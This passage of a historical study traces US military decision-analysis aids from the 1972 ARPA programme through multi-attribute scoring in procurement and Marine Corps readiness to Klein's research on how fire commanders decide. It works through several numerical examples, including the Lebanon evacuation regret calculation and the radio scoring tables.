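ARPA began funding the work with an order dated 7 August 1972. Kelly and Peterson record one contract under that order, worth $442,207 and running from October 1972 to June 1974. It paid Decisions and Designs to study how to improve judgments of probability and value, hold workshops for Defense Department staff, write its handbook, and support analysts at DIA and the Naval Intelligence Support Center. The whole programme must have cost much more, since this was one contract with one firm, but the total is unclear.

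Five organisations took part in the program in 1977, according to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977). Much of their work was basic research. For example, Raiffa's group at Harvard was starting to study negotiation, and psychologists at Perceptronics were studying how people misjudge probabilities. Staff at Decisions and Designs tried the methods on users' problems. Until then, decision analysis had been slow and expensive because a skilled analyst usually had to guide the client through every step. A computer program that prompted officers for the right numbers might make the analyst unnecessary.

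The Office of Naval Research was running its own project on aids for naval task force commanders, called Operational Decision Aids, and Decisions and Designs worked on that too. Brown (1978), in *Research on Decision-Analytic Technology*, describes a difficulty in modelling a commander's choices. Standard decision analysis assumes that once he has the results of a reconnaissance flight, he will certainly take whichever action the model then rates best. But he will also know things that the model leaves out. Brown's alternative treats his later action as uncertain and gives it a probability. Decisions and Designs built a prototype with a graphic display to do this.

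A Pennsylvania contractor, Applied Psychological Services, tested at least two of the Navy's aids. Siegel and Madden (1980), in *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids*, found that an aid for timing strikes increased the validity of decisions fivefold, though the benefit varied with the difficulty of the problem and the user's experience. If validity had a maximum score, unaided decisions reached at most a fifth of it, so the tests may have used problems that people handle very badly without a computer. Madden and Siegel (1980) later evaluated an aid for electronic warfare and emission control (limiting the radar and radio signals that give away a ship's position). The tests used prototypes and don't show whether any task force commander used the aids at sea.

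### OPINT and the evacuation of Lebanon

OPINT was an aid for a single choice that depended on one main uncertainty. The user listed the options, the possible outcomes of the uncertain event and the criteria, then entered a probability for each outcome, a weight for each criterion, and a score on each criterion for every combination of option and outcome. The program calculated an expected value for each option, and the user could adjust the numbers to see whether the ranking changed.

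Kelly and Gulick's *Decision Template Concept* (1979) illustrates this type of analysis with a real case. In May 1976, twelve intelligence and operations officers at US European Command headquarters had to recommend how far to alert the Sixth Fleet in case Americans had to leave Lebanon. After several hours they had four options, ranging from normal operations to a reinforced evacuation force with extra communications and airlift. About half the officers favoured normal operations, which would not interrupt the fleet's training or add to the political tension. The others wanted a stronger posture but disagreed about which one.

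The officers considered five outcomes. There might be no evacuation, a safe evacuation of 300 or 2,000 people, or an evacuation of 2,000 or 6,000 in which the troops had to fight their way in and out. They scored each combination by regret, meaning how sorry a commander would be, given that outcome, that he had not chosen differently. Zero meant no regret and 100 the most. Their criteria were the risk to the people awaiting evacuation, with a weight of 43, political embarrassment, with 30, and the fleet's readiness and flexibility, with 27 between them. If the fleet was operating normally and 300 people had to leave safely, the regret was 10 for risk, 40 for embarrassment and zero for the rest:

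0.43 × 10 + 0.30 × 40 ≈ 16

The same calculation for the weakest and strongest postures gives these totals:

| Outcome | Normal operations | Strongest posture |
|---|---|---|
| No evacuation | 0 | 30 |
| Safe evacuation of 300 | 16 | 27 |
| Safe evacuation of 2,000 | 31 | 27 |
| Evacuation under fire | 73 | 27 |

If the only possibilities are no evacuation and an evacuation under fire, and the second has probability *p*, the expected regret is 73*p* for normal operations and 27*p* + 30(1 − *p*) for the strongest posture. The strongest posture therefore has the lower expected regret when *p* is above about 0.4. An officer who wanted the strongest posture and one who wanted normal operations could use this to find out whether they disagreed about the chance of fighting or about the weights.

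The hard part was estimating the probability of an evacuation under fire, which depended on the coming Lebanese elections, what the Syrian army did, and whether Israel became involved. OPINT could handle only one uncertain event, so the officers had to work out the combined effect of these developments before they could enter a number.

### EVAL and the warning model

EVAL was a program for multi-attribute scoring. It ran on the IBM 5100, an early portable computer, and could compare eight options on attributes divided into as many as eight levels of detail. The user entered ratings and weights, but no probabilities, and EVAL calculated a total for each option, as in the missile-site example. Like OPINT, it took the user through the steps one at a time, so in principle an officer needed no training in decision analysis.

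Decisions and Designs built the third aid, for intelligence staffs, with money from the Air Force and ARPA. Analysts monitored 120 indicators of a threat, and the program continuously converted them into a probability for each of several possible hostile actions. This was PIP on a larger scale, and small errors could have compounded. If the program had simply multiplied 120 likelihood ratios, each 10 percent too high, the resulting odds would have been more than 90,000 times too high.

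The model was hierarchical, which limits this danger. Indicators bear on intermediate conclusions, and those conclusions bear on what the enemy will do, as in Johnson and Halpin's staged version of PIP. Suppose an enemy masses troops with probability 0.9 if he means to attack and 0.1 if he does not. However many indicators point to massing, they can multiply the odds of an attack by no more than nine. This protection depends on the designers having grouped the indicators correctly, and it does not correct a wrong estimate at the upper level.

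### The trial at European Command

The main trial began in October 1976. Fischer and colleagues describe the site only as a major US command headquarters, but Decisions and Designs identifies it as European Command. ARPA's team delivered an IBM 5100 computer to the headquarters and one to each of its Army, Navy and Air Force commands. The operations staff received programs for screening options and for multi-attribute scoring. The intelligence staff received a program for diagramming how events influence one another and another for building hierarchical models like the warning aid. After introductory training, the team returned about every six weeks to teach and help with current problems.

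In twelve months the four headquarters produced some 45 models. Staff officers started and built most of them, and decision analysts built others together with the users. About half of the models contributed to the command's recommendations or studies, and two, one from each staff, were important enough for briefings in Washington. ARPA had planned to stop in April 1977 but extended the work to March 1978. European Command also issued a formal statement that it needed decision aids. In it the command asked for further research and development, so it evidently did not regard the aids as finished.

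These are good results for a first year. Officers with other duties chose to build models, and some of their conclusions went up the chain of command. But this was still a trial, with the developers returning every six weeks. Kelly, who oversaw the trial for Decisions and Designs, also wrote the main assessment of it, which he called anecdotal.

The users' comments were mostly about communication. One staff officer said that an aid had helped him get a recommendation approved in three days, although the process required fifteen people to agree and normally took two and a half weeks. A senior commander looked at the probabilities behind another recommendation and discovered that his intelligence staff thought one event much more likely than another. He had believed they thought the opposite. The ceasefire sentence had revealed the same kind of misunderstanding, and in both cases writing down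 the probabilities was enough to expose it. Users also liked briefing from the computer, because a listener who doubted an assumption could have it changed on the spot.

In a rough comparison at the National War College, student teams with and without an aid worked through the same political and military simulation. They reached the same general conclusion, but the faculty found the aided team's case far more compelling. An officer seeking approval would welcome this, but his commander has some reason to worry that the aid made a recommendation more persuasive without changing it.

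About a third of the users could not or would not structure a problem correctly, although the programs were supposed to help them do it. Others forgot why they had entered a particular number, which was awkward when one officer had to defend a model that several offices had contributed to. Users often spent most of their time thinking of options and had little left to compare them. Officers tended to stop at the first option that met their minimum requirements, and the program could only rank the options it received. One of the more successful users said that, after intensive practice, structuring a problem often gave him the answer without the computer.

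Operations officers were generalists who wanted to build their own models, while intelligence officers were specialists who preferred finished models designed for their particular problems. Decisions and Designs thought the hierarchical model a "very logical and compelling solution" to the problem of merging reports from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Analysts were uncomfortable with the exact probabilities in the 120-indicator warning model, which was probably on trial at the same headquarters. Fischer and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the freedom of vague wording.

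A record of successful forecasts might have won the analysts over if they distrusted the model. If they missed the freedom, such a record would have made matters worse, because their own judgment would have been easier to check against the model's forecasts. The model had not been running long enough to have a record, so nobody could find out which explanation was right.

### Why nobody could show that decisions improved

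A busy headquarters would not give OPINT to one staff and withhold it from another for an experiment. Fischer and colleagues thought that even asking for this would soon end the headquarters' interest in the aids. The programme therefore could not easily find out whether officers should use the aids while also persuading them to do so.

Even a willing headquarters would have made too few decisions to test an aid properly. Suppose a staff chooses well 60 percent of the time without an aid and 70 percent with one, which would be a valuable improvement. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 350 decisions with the aid and 350 without it to have a good chance of detecting that improvement. At 45 decisions a year, the aided ones alone would have taken nearly eight years. The decisions would also have concerned quite different subjects, most of which would never come up again.

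Someone would then have had to judge which decisions were good, and a decision's outcome is a poor guide to its quality. If the officers in the Lebanon case had put the chance of an evacuation under fire at 20 percent and otherwise expected no evacuation, normal operations would have come out highest on their own scores. There would still have been a one-in-five chance of the fleet being badly placed when the fighting started, and an inquiry would then probably have blamed the officers for a decision that was right given what they knew.

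Decisions and Designs looked for other ways to measure the benefit. Brown describes an attempt, with a mathematician from Cambridge, to estimate the dollar value of an analysis from how much it reduced the expected loss from choosing irrationally. The researchers tried this on three finished analyses. But the estimate depends on someone's judgment of what a perfect analysis would have recommended, so it is not independent evidence.

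When the firm installed two successor aids at the Pentagon in 1979, Kelly and Gulick reported that an experiment with a control group was impractical there too. They suggested that users and observers score the aids on fifteen criteria, such as ease of use, the number of options considered and the time needed to reach a solution. The only two criteria that concerned results were whether the choice was consistent with the decision maker's own beliefs and values and whether the aid kept a record of the reasons. An aid could therefore score well on all fifteen even if its users kept making bad decisions.

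The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked in the same programme, compared decision analysis to psychotherapy. Both had grown quickly, supported by a coherent theory and, in Decisions and Designs' summary of his paper, "anecdotal evidence of having helped some clients". He pointed out that established methods existed for evaluating such help, and thought they might show where decision analysis was worth its cost.

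*Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid* (Christen and Samet, 1980) describes a laboratory test of OPINT that had both a control group and right answers. Christen and Samet worked for Perceptronics, which had not built the program. They tested 24 experienced naval intelligence analysts, half of whom used OPINT. Each analyst worked through two crises, one in a familiar setting and one in an unfamiliar one. In one crisis the evidence pointed towards an attack, and in the other it pointed away from one. The researchers had checked in a preliminary study that readers drew these conclusions. After each of five intelligence summaries, the analyst judged what the enemy intended and recommended one of four courses of action.

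The analysts with OPINT made significantly more correct decisions when an attack was coming, but not when there was no attack. Christen and Samet attributed this partly to differences between the stories and partly to the analysts' cautious values. A real warning staff spends most of its time in months when no attack is coming, and the aid gave no clear benefit in that situation.

The analysts also often ignored OPINT, although it calculated its recommendations from their own probabilities and values. Following those recommendations would have given them a third more correct decisions. Christen and Samet concluded that developers had to build users' confidence in the aid. At a headquarters, an officer who overrules the program may know something that the model leaves out. These analysts would have done better to follow OPINT, but they could not have known that at the time.

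### The Joint Chiefs and the Army

The successor aids went to the Joint Operations Division, which handled current operations for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. OPSEL, which was related to OPINT, needed a well-trained user and took three to five hours. R-SCREEN, a multi-attribute aid with ready-made lists of criteria, took about an hour. Its first list was for deciding whether to reinforce troops or make a show of force. Both aids were running in the Pentagon by April 1979. By June the staff had used R-SCREEN but paid less attention to OPSEL. Seven generals and admirals and about twenty staff officers had received briefings by then.

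*Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids* (Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, 1984) reports that two outside evaluators, Sage and White, then studied R-SCREEN through interviews, documents and questionnaires. Their respondents thought it was logically sound and expected it to improve decisions, but doubted that it met the division's needs or was quick enough in a crisis. They also feared that senior officers with their own ways of deciding would not accept it. The division did not adopt R-SCREEN.

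The Marine Corps, meanwhile, had put a very similar program into routine use for measuring combat readiness. Adelman and colleagues attribute the difference to user involvement, because Marine colonels had worked with the developers for a year, whereas the Joint Operations Division had no part in developing R-SCREEN. This is plausible, but Kelly and Gulick had described considerable contact with users. Officers from European Command reviewed the design, and the division's own operators commented every week and the developers changed the program in response. Still, they were consulted about a product that already existed, which is less involvement than the colonels had. The tasks also differed. Readiness inspections recur and use the same criteria each time, while every crisis is new, so these two cases cannot establish whether user involvement or the type of task mattered more.

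The comparison comes from a report on a colloquium that Decisions and Designs held with the Army Research Institute on 21 April 1980. Four of the firm's employees wrote the report, but Ruth Phelps, one of the institute's four representatives, contributed substantially to the manuscript and to the colloquium's content. Another representative was Stanley Halpin, who had tested the staged version of PIP on intelligence officers. The institute's technical director says in a foreword that the guidelines should help developers fit aids into the organisations that use them. The report also carries a notice that its findings are not an official Army position. The institute evidently still thought the aids worth pursuing and saw getting people to use them as the problem, but it is harder to say what the Army's field commanders thought.

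The firm had also become less optimistic. In 1977 it had reported "continued favorable user interest" from European Command. Its staff now wrote of the "historical failure of most decision aids to generate user enthusiasm". They attributed this to a principle from behavioural psychology that people respond more to immediate and certain effects than to delayed and doubtful ones. An officer must put time and effort into using an aid at once, often under pressure. The benefit comes later if at all, and an unlucky outcome can hide it. Senior officers particularly disliked typing, which felt like clerical work and was embarrassing to do badly in front of others.

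Adelman and colleagues contrasted the aids with video games such as Space Invaders, which used similar electronics and had spread quickly. They recommended simple controls, instant responses, progress charts, and breaks for puzzles, jokes or recorded music as a reward for finishing a stage. Better controls would have removed a nuisance but would not have resolved the main objections to R-SCREEN, which concerned senior officers' habits and the pace of a crisis.

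### After the developers left

European Command's aids are hard to trace after ARPA's extension ran out in March 1978. In June 1979 Kelly and Gulick wrote that its operations staff had used decision aids in crises over the previous two years, which suggests that some use continued after the regular visits were due to stop. They also wrote that one of the main users, Navy captain Michael Hayes, had moved to Washington and was advising them informally. A Captain Michael Hayes, presumably the same man, was at ARPA by May 1980, helping to monitor the laboratory test of OPINT. It is not known how long the remaining officers kept using the programs, or whether anyone ordered them to stop.

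The conditions for lasting use were poor. At the end of the first year the developers were still doing the training, and Decisions and Designs wrote that the commands needed materials to train their own people. Officers change posts every few years, so without such materials each departure would have removed someone who knew how to build a model, and about a third of newcomers could be expected to struggle. This explanation is an inference from the state of the trial in 1977, and no known document gives it as the reason the aids fell out of use.

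DIA had gone further in one respect, because by the autumn of 1977 it was training several hundred analysts to state probabilities. Ten others were working with an IBM 5100 to see whether the agency could use probability models as well. It is also unclear what happened to that group.

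## Multi-attribute scoring in procurement and readiness, where decision analysis lasted

While European Command was trying ARPA's portable computers, Decisions and Designs was also applying multi-attribute scoring, the method behind EVAL, to radios, Marine battalions and budgets. None of this work required estimating what an enemy would do. The Marine Corps' readiness evaluation is the clearest case of routine use. Marines were running it themselves by 1983 and still run a descendant of it.

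### Weights and close results

Suppose a panel must choose between two armoured vehicles. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Weight | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Mobility | 0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 70 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 66 | 64 |

One member thinks mobility matters as much as protection and proposes weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With those weights, Vehicle A scores 62 and Vehicle B scores 66, so the order reverses in this sensitivity test, as it did in the one on the missile sites.

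Finding the point at which the order changes is even more useful. If the panel moves an amount of weight *t* from protection to mobility, A loses 40*t* and B gains 20*t*. The gap of 2 points closes when 60*t* = 2, so the vehicles tie once protection's weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.47. Nobody can defend a weight that precisely, so the panel should treat the result as a draw. Raising B's protection score from 60 to 64 would also produce a tie, so testing its armour again might help more than discussing the weights further.

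A weight has to reflect how much the options differ on an attribute as well as how much the attribute matters in general. If the two vehicles had identical armour, protection would not help to choose between them, however important it was. Chinnis, Kelly and colleagues (1975) likewise note in *Single Channel Ground and Airborne Radio System (SINCGARS) Evaluation Model* that a radio's ability to relay signals is important but deserves little or no weight if every candidate does it equally well.

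### The Army radio study

In December 1974 the Army set up a task force to recommend combat radios for the years after 1980. The Army could keep its current radios with minor changes, improve them substantially, continue with a new set already in development, or design a new family. Chinnis and his co-authors built a scoring model to compare these options, with funding from the task force and ARPA.

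The model divided military value into technical utility, meaning how well the equipment worked as a radio, and operational acceptability, which included weight, survivability and training. Task force members who represented the users helped set the structure and weights in working sessions. They also drew curves that converted each measurement into a value from 0 to 1. For example, a radio that took 20 minutes to install in an aircraft still scored 0.6, whereas the curve for data transmission errors worked almost like a pass mark. The model covered two types of battle, four kinds of terrain, and radios carried by soldiers, vehicles and aircraft. It needed 94 curves and almost 1,300 pieces of data.

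The analysts calculated technical utility by multiplying dependability by technical performance, because a radio that keeps breaking down is useless however good its range. The current radios scored 0.49 for dependability and 0.70 for performance, which gave a technical utility of 0.34. Averaging the two scores would have given about 0.6 and hidden the radios' poor dependability. For the overall score, the analysts gave technical utility and operational acceptability equal weight.

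| Option | Technical utility | Operational acceptability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War radios (for comparison) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Current radios | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Improved current radios | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Set in development | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| New family | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The analysts included the Korean War radios as a check on the model, which would obviously be wrong if it rated them highly. The two newer designs scored higher than the current and improved radios in both columns, so they would rank above them however the columns were weighted.

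The choice between the newer designs was much closer. The analysts also tested equal weights within each column and reported that the order of the radios did not change. This is true of each column separately, but averaging the two columns then gives 0.64 for the set in development and 0.635 for the new family, so the new family's small lead disappears. The study was good evidence against keeping the old radios, but it gave almost no reason to prefer one new design to the other on military value.

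Cost therefore mattered more. Experts gave probability distributions for the price of each component, and a computer combined them. The most likely price of an improved current radio for aircraft was $3,980, against $1,970 for one from the new family. The new family was also cheaper in vehicles, though not as a backpack set. Chinnis and colleagues concluded that the new family offered the best value. They added that the set in development would compare well if its vehicle version used a cheaper auxiliary receiver instead of a second transmitter, saving about $500.

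Fischer and colleagues report that an elaborate, independently built simulation reached the same result as the scoring study but took three times as long and cost ten times as much. They do not give the actual hours or dollars, and Kelly co-wrote both the study and the review. The agreement is reassuring, but both models would have been wrong if the estimates for the unbuilt family were wrong. The task force continued to run the scoring model with new data and used it to justify its recommendation to superiors. The Army began deploying a radio under the SINCGARS name in 1988, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

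### The Marine Corps readiness model

The Marine Corps model was designed to assess whether an infantry battalion was ready to fight, a question that comes up regularly. It divided the battalion's mission into 13 performance standards, and divided those into tasks and sub-tasks, with up to 800 items to rate. A program combined the ratings into an overall measure of readiness.

Fischer and his co-authors thought 800 items were probably far more than the purpose required, and the analysts who built the model agreed. But the sponsor wanted a comprehensive model that could also show exactly what needed correcting. If all 800 items had equal weight, raising one from complete failure to a perfect score would add only an eighth of a point to a 100-point total. The extra detail therefore adds little to the total, but a commander can use the list of failures without looking at the total.

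Marine officials estimated that the model cut the effort of evaluation by 75 percent and called it the best method yet devised. Both statements come from the developers' reports. The estimate concerns labour and does not show that battalions with high scores fought better. Still, the Marine Corps formally adopted the model, which is stronger evidence of satisfaction than the officials' praise.

How much the users contributed is less certain than the later comparison with R-SCREEN suggests. Adelman and his co-authors wrote that Marine colonels worked with the developers for a year, but in 1977 Decisions and Designs had called the project an intensive short-term effort. According to the 1977 report, Marines had also drafted the structure and attributes beforehand. If so, the developers were helping to automate an evaluation that the Marine Corps already wanted.

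The result became known as the Marine Corps Combat Readiness Evaluation System. Conatser (1983), in *Marine Corps Combat Readiness Evaluation System (MCCRES)*, describes Marines observing and grading other Marines in simulated combat, so the system no longer depended on its developers. Conatser interviewed evaluators and concluded that the system could not measure readiness if they did their job badly, a problem that changing the weights could not fix.

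Twenty years later, *Evaluating Operational Readiness for Fixed-Wing Tactical Aviation Units* (Hoing, 2003) reported that Marine squadrons had used the system for more than 25 years. Hoing, a Marine lieutenant colonel, thought it a sound framework for judging tactical readiness, but out of date and inadequate for judging whether squadrons could deploy quickly and operate with other forces. The order governing it for these squadrons had not changed since 1994, so the system may have lasted partly because of inertia.

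Readiness evaluations have continued without the weighted total. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Combat Readiness Evaluation (MCCRE)* (2019) requires units to undergo one at least every two years, or once per deployment cycle if that is more frequent. Evaluators work through checklists and rate the unit "Trained", "Partially Trained" or "Untrained" on each essential task, but the order contains no instruction to combine these ratings into a score. *3rd Marine Division Executes 2026 Combined Marine Corps Combat Readiness Evaluation* (Ladd, 2026) reports that the division held such an evaluation in January 2026. More numerical scoring may return, as the Marine Corps Association describes a proposed five-point scale, from novice to mastery, that would turn evaluators' notes into scores.

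The Army also measures readiness regularly, but it chose a different rule from weighted scoring. *Eliminating the Weakest Link Approach to Army Unit Readiness* describes a system that rates a unit's personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training, and uses the lowest of the four ratings as the overall result. A unit with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30 would average 75 under equal weights but get 30 under this rule. The rule has some logic, since ample equipment does not make up for untrained crews. But the paper reports that commanders tend to upgrade their units' ratings subjectively, and it proposes a more flexible measure based on decision analysis.

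### Dividing a budget among eight sponsors

The Marine Corps also used scoring to decide which new equipment to include in its spending plan for 1979 to 1983. For 1980 alone, it had approved requirements costing $286 million but expected to have $75 million. Eight headquarters sponsors each represented some of these requirements. *An Application of Cost-Benefit Analysis to the USMC Program Objectives Memorandum (POM)* (Buede and Peterson, 1977) describes how the sponsors used to meet in a "smoke-filled" room, each with a ranked list, and give up their lowest-ranked items until the total fitted the budget.

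A ranking does not show how much better one item is than the next, and this one took no account of price. Buede and Peterson illustrate the problem with ten imaginary items. The three with the highest benefit scores (100, 99 and 95) total 294 points and cost $108 million. Choosing by benefit per dollar instead gives six items totaling 475 points for $78 million.

The analysts also tested the scores by showing each sponsor two packages of roughly equal cost, one chosen by benefit per dollar and the other by benefit alone. They asked whether he really preferred the first, and by roughly how much. If his answer did not match his scores, he adjusted the scores. Scores of 100, 99 and 95 are often little more than a ranking written as numbers, and comparing packages forced the sponsors to say how large the differences were. Each sponsor was satisfied with his scale after three or four rounds.

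The analysts then had to combine the eight scales into one. A panel of "honest-brokers", officers from staff sections that sponsored no equipment, scored one item from each sponsor's list, and the analysts rescaled the rest of the list to match. Suppose a sponsor gives his best item 100 and a minor one 50, although he privately thinks the minor one deserves 25. If the panel scores the minor item at 10, his best item gets 20 on the common scale. If he had given the minor item 25, his best item would have got 40. The analysts explained this penalty to the sponsors in advance. The penalty applies only if the panel picks an item whose score the sponsor inflated, but a sponsor who does not know which item the panel will pick takes a risk by exaggerating.

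The sponsors and the panel wrote short justifications of their scores, which the Marine Corps used to brief its recommendations. Staff could also see immediately what would drop out of the plan if a price changed or someone added an item. Headquarters used the aid extensively for the 1979 plan, and Decisions and Designs wrote a guide to the method in 1981. The guide shows that the work continued with the firm's support, so it is less certain that this aid reached routine use.

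### Later acquisition cases and current practice

By late 1977 two Navy and three Army procurements were using multi-attribute scoring, and the developers had briefed the managers of all the Army's major equipment programmes. Buede and Bresnick (1992), in *Applications of Decision Analysis to the Military Systems Acquisition Process*, later described five applications, which between them covered most of the process of buying a weapon:

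| Decision | Stage |
|---|---|
| What the Marine Corps should require of a mobile protected weapons system | Choosing a concept |
| Which mix of air defence weapons should protect the Army's forward area | Demonstration and validation |
| Which proposal for a light armored vehicle the Army and Marine Corps should prefer | Full-scale development |
| Whether the Army or the Air Force should be the proponent for the Patriot missile system | Production and fielding |
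| Which projects the Marine Corps should fund first | Budgeting, throughout the process |

The Patriot decision was about which service should take the leading role, rather than about a piece of equipment. In the mobile weapons case, the analysts also used the scoring model to tell industry what the Marine Corps wanted. Both uses depend on stating priorities clearly.

In an updated version under the same title, Buede, Bresnick and colleagues (2007) wrote that they had supported major acquisition decisions since 1977, through at least ten official changes to the process. Few of the methods in the earlier cases survived even one reorganisation. But Buede and Bresnick were consultants describing their own work, and this report counts a consultants' study as a trial, even if clients repeatedly ask for more. Their account shows lasting demand for decision analysis, but not how often defence officials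 used the method without consultants or how many studies clients ignored.

In 1991, Francis and Stonebraker of the Air Force Academy investigated whether formal scoring would help the Air Force choose contractors, which suggests that it was not yet standard. Current US procurement law requires an agency to tell bidders which significant factors it will judge them on and how important each one is. A scoring model needs much of the same information, but officials can describe the factors and their importance in words and need not calculate a total score.

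Before buying a major system, defence agencies also compare the possible solutions in an analysis of alternatives. Whittington, Brobst and Harder describe one on training systems for the Marine Corps. The Corps wanted a detailed method to justify its spending because outside guidance required more concrete analysis and measures of return on investment. Decision analysis has lasted in acquisition largely as part of the justification that a programme has to produce anyway.

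### What these tasks offered

Fischer and his co-authors concluded in 1978 that their methods were most impressive on "rather discrete, slow, important problems". The radio study fits this description. The task force had months to argue about its weights, and the Army did not begin deploying the new radios until thirteen years after the analysts reported. R-SCREEN took an hour, which might have been too long in a crisis.

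Building a model was also worthwhile for tasks that recurred. The Marine Corps could apply the same readiness standards to one battalion after another and reuse much of its budget method in the next planning round. Equipment purchases vary more, but they pass through similar stages and raise similar questions about cost, performance and support.

Officials in these tasks also had to explain their choices to superiors, to other services and eventually to Congress. Buede and his colleagues describe the goal of the acquisition process as "defensible decisions". A table of weights and scores helps officials defend a choice, which gives them a reason to use scoring even when nobody can prove that it improves the decision.

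Finally, much of the disagreement was about values. Analysts can measure a radio's range or test a vehicle's armour, and someone usually has the authority to decide how much each should count. In a civilian case that Fischer and colleagues describe, experts on child development could not agree on the weights for judging research programmes, so the analysts used those of the agency's director. A director can decide what an agency should value, but cannot settle by authority whether the Soviet Union will attack. Disagreement about weights may also matter less than people expect. Experts who disagreed about how to weight measures of water quality still produced very similar overall ratings when an analyst applied their separate models to real samples.

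The division between values and facts was incomplete, since the radio study depended on forecasts of cost and performance. Engineers could check those forecasts as prototypes appeared, but the CIA's analysts had no comparable way to test their opinions about a war that had not happened.

### Scoring a choice already made

A panel that already wants Vehicle B can easily get the model to recommend it by moving a little weight from protection to mobility and describing the new weights as its considered priorities. In the radio study, Chinnis and his co-authors advised that if a model clashed badly with expert opinion about existing equipment, the analysts should find the cause and modify the model to agree better with informed judgment. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but a panel could also use it to keep adjusting the model until its favourite won. Superiors would then see a numerical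 result and might not know how many earlier versions had ranked another choice first.

The analysts answered that scoring leaves an "auditable trail" from the measurements to the conclusion. Officials can also rationalise a choice in a memorandum, but its readers cannot recalculate the result with different priorities. A sceptic with the radio model could confirm that the old radios lost under any weighting of the two main headings, and could also discover that the new family's lead depended on the finer weights.

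This is a good reply when critics have access to the model and time to examine it, but it is weaker for a model with 1,300 inputs. Decisions and Designs admitted that no single person could grasp all the judgments in its largest models, and began storing the reasons for each score in the computer. Changing the weights also cannot reveal an option or attribute that the panel left out at the start. The Marine Corps budget procedure had better protection than a record that somebody might later inspect, because officers with no equipment of their own to promote set the common scale, and the eight sponsors were competing for the same money.

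## The turn to studying experienced commanders, 1985 to 2000

Multi-attribute scoring lasted in work where officials had months to decide. Officers in a crisis have hours or minutes, and the aids ARPA had funded for them had not caught on. In 1985 the Army Research Institute began paying psychologists to study how experienced commanders decide without aids. They concluded that experts under pressure seldom compare options, which put their findings at odds with decision analysis.

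### Klein's interviews with fire commanders

Gary Klein ran a small psychology firm in Yellow Springs, Ohio. He and his colleagues chose to interview officers who direct firefighting because these officers regularly make urgent decisions with lives at stake. The institute was still interested in decision aids. Its technical director, Edgar Johnson, wrote in his foreword to *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) that experts' knowledge could provide the basis for future aids. He was presumably the Johnson who had tried a staged version of PIP on intelligence officers in 1974.

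The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average. In about two hours, each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it to establish the order of events and ask what he had noticed, what he was trying to achieve and what else he had considered. They collected 32 incidents, nearly all fires, and identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently. By the officers' estimates, 78 percent of these decisions took less than a minute.

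The officers usually considered only one option. Klein and his co-authors had expected them to save time by comparing only two, and had thought this a radical hypothesis.

| How the officer arrived at an action | Oil fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
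| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The oil fire, at a pumping station, took a week to contain, and the local firefighters had never seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," their commander said. They argued for days, then brought in consultants who saw at once what to do. Officers compared options at 36 percent of the decision points in this fire, against 7 percent elsewhere. Klein and his colleagues inferred that people compare options when they lack the experience to recognise a good one. That is plausible, but these firefighters also had more time and decided in groups, and either could have led to more comparison.

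### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. A commander first sizes up the scene and recognises it as a familiar type. From this he knows which goals are realistic, which signs to watch and what should happen next. He also thinks of a usual response, and of others to consider in turn. He checks the first response by imagining how it would go. If he foresees no serious trouble, he carries it out. Otherwise he changes it or moves on to the next one. He never compares plans with each other, and he always has one ready if he runs out of time.

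In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the sign supports on a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. In less than a minute, their commander considered three pieces of equipment. He first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. A strap, also standard equipment, had the same drawback. He tried to think of another way to use it, gave up, and then remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten from behind.

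The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. ARPA's contractors had noticed that staff officers tended to stop at the first option that met their minimum requirements. They had treated this as a weakness, while Klein and his colleagues described much the same habit as a skill. The rescue supports both views, because searching for more options might have led the commander to think of the rope but would have taken time the woman might not have had.

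Recognition also helps commanders notice when events do not fit a familiar pattern. A lieutenant's crew was spraying what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet for its heat. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought he had noticed that so much heat, so little noise and so little response to water do not normally occur together.

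### What interviews after the event can establish

The officers did not think of themselves as choosing between options. The interviewers asked about comparisons first and turned to other explanations only when the officers denied making any, so the officers were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. But people can weigh alternatives without being aware of it, and an interview cannot rule that out.

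The share of decisions made by comparing options also depends on what counts as a decision. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. Every decision they added this way lowered the share. If half of the 127 recognised cases had only foolish alternatives and the researchers had left them out, the share would have risen from 12 percent to about 20 percent. Most decisions would still have involved no comparison, so the main finding holds, but the exact percentage means little. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

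Memory is another problem because a third of the incidents were more than three years old and there was usually no recording to check the officer's account against. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm support for the model, and said they had studied how officers decided, not whether their decisions were correct. So even if the model describes experts perfectly, the interviews don't show that the same experts would have done worse with an aid.

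### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

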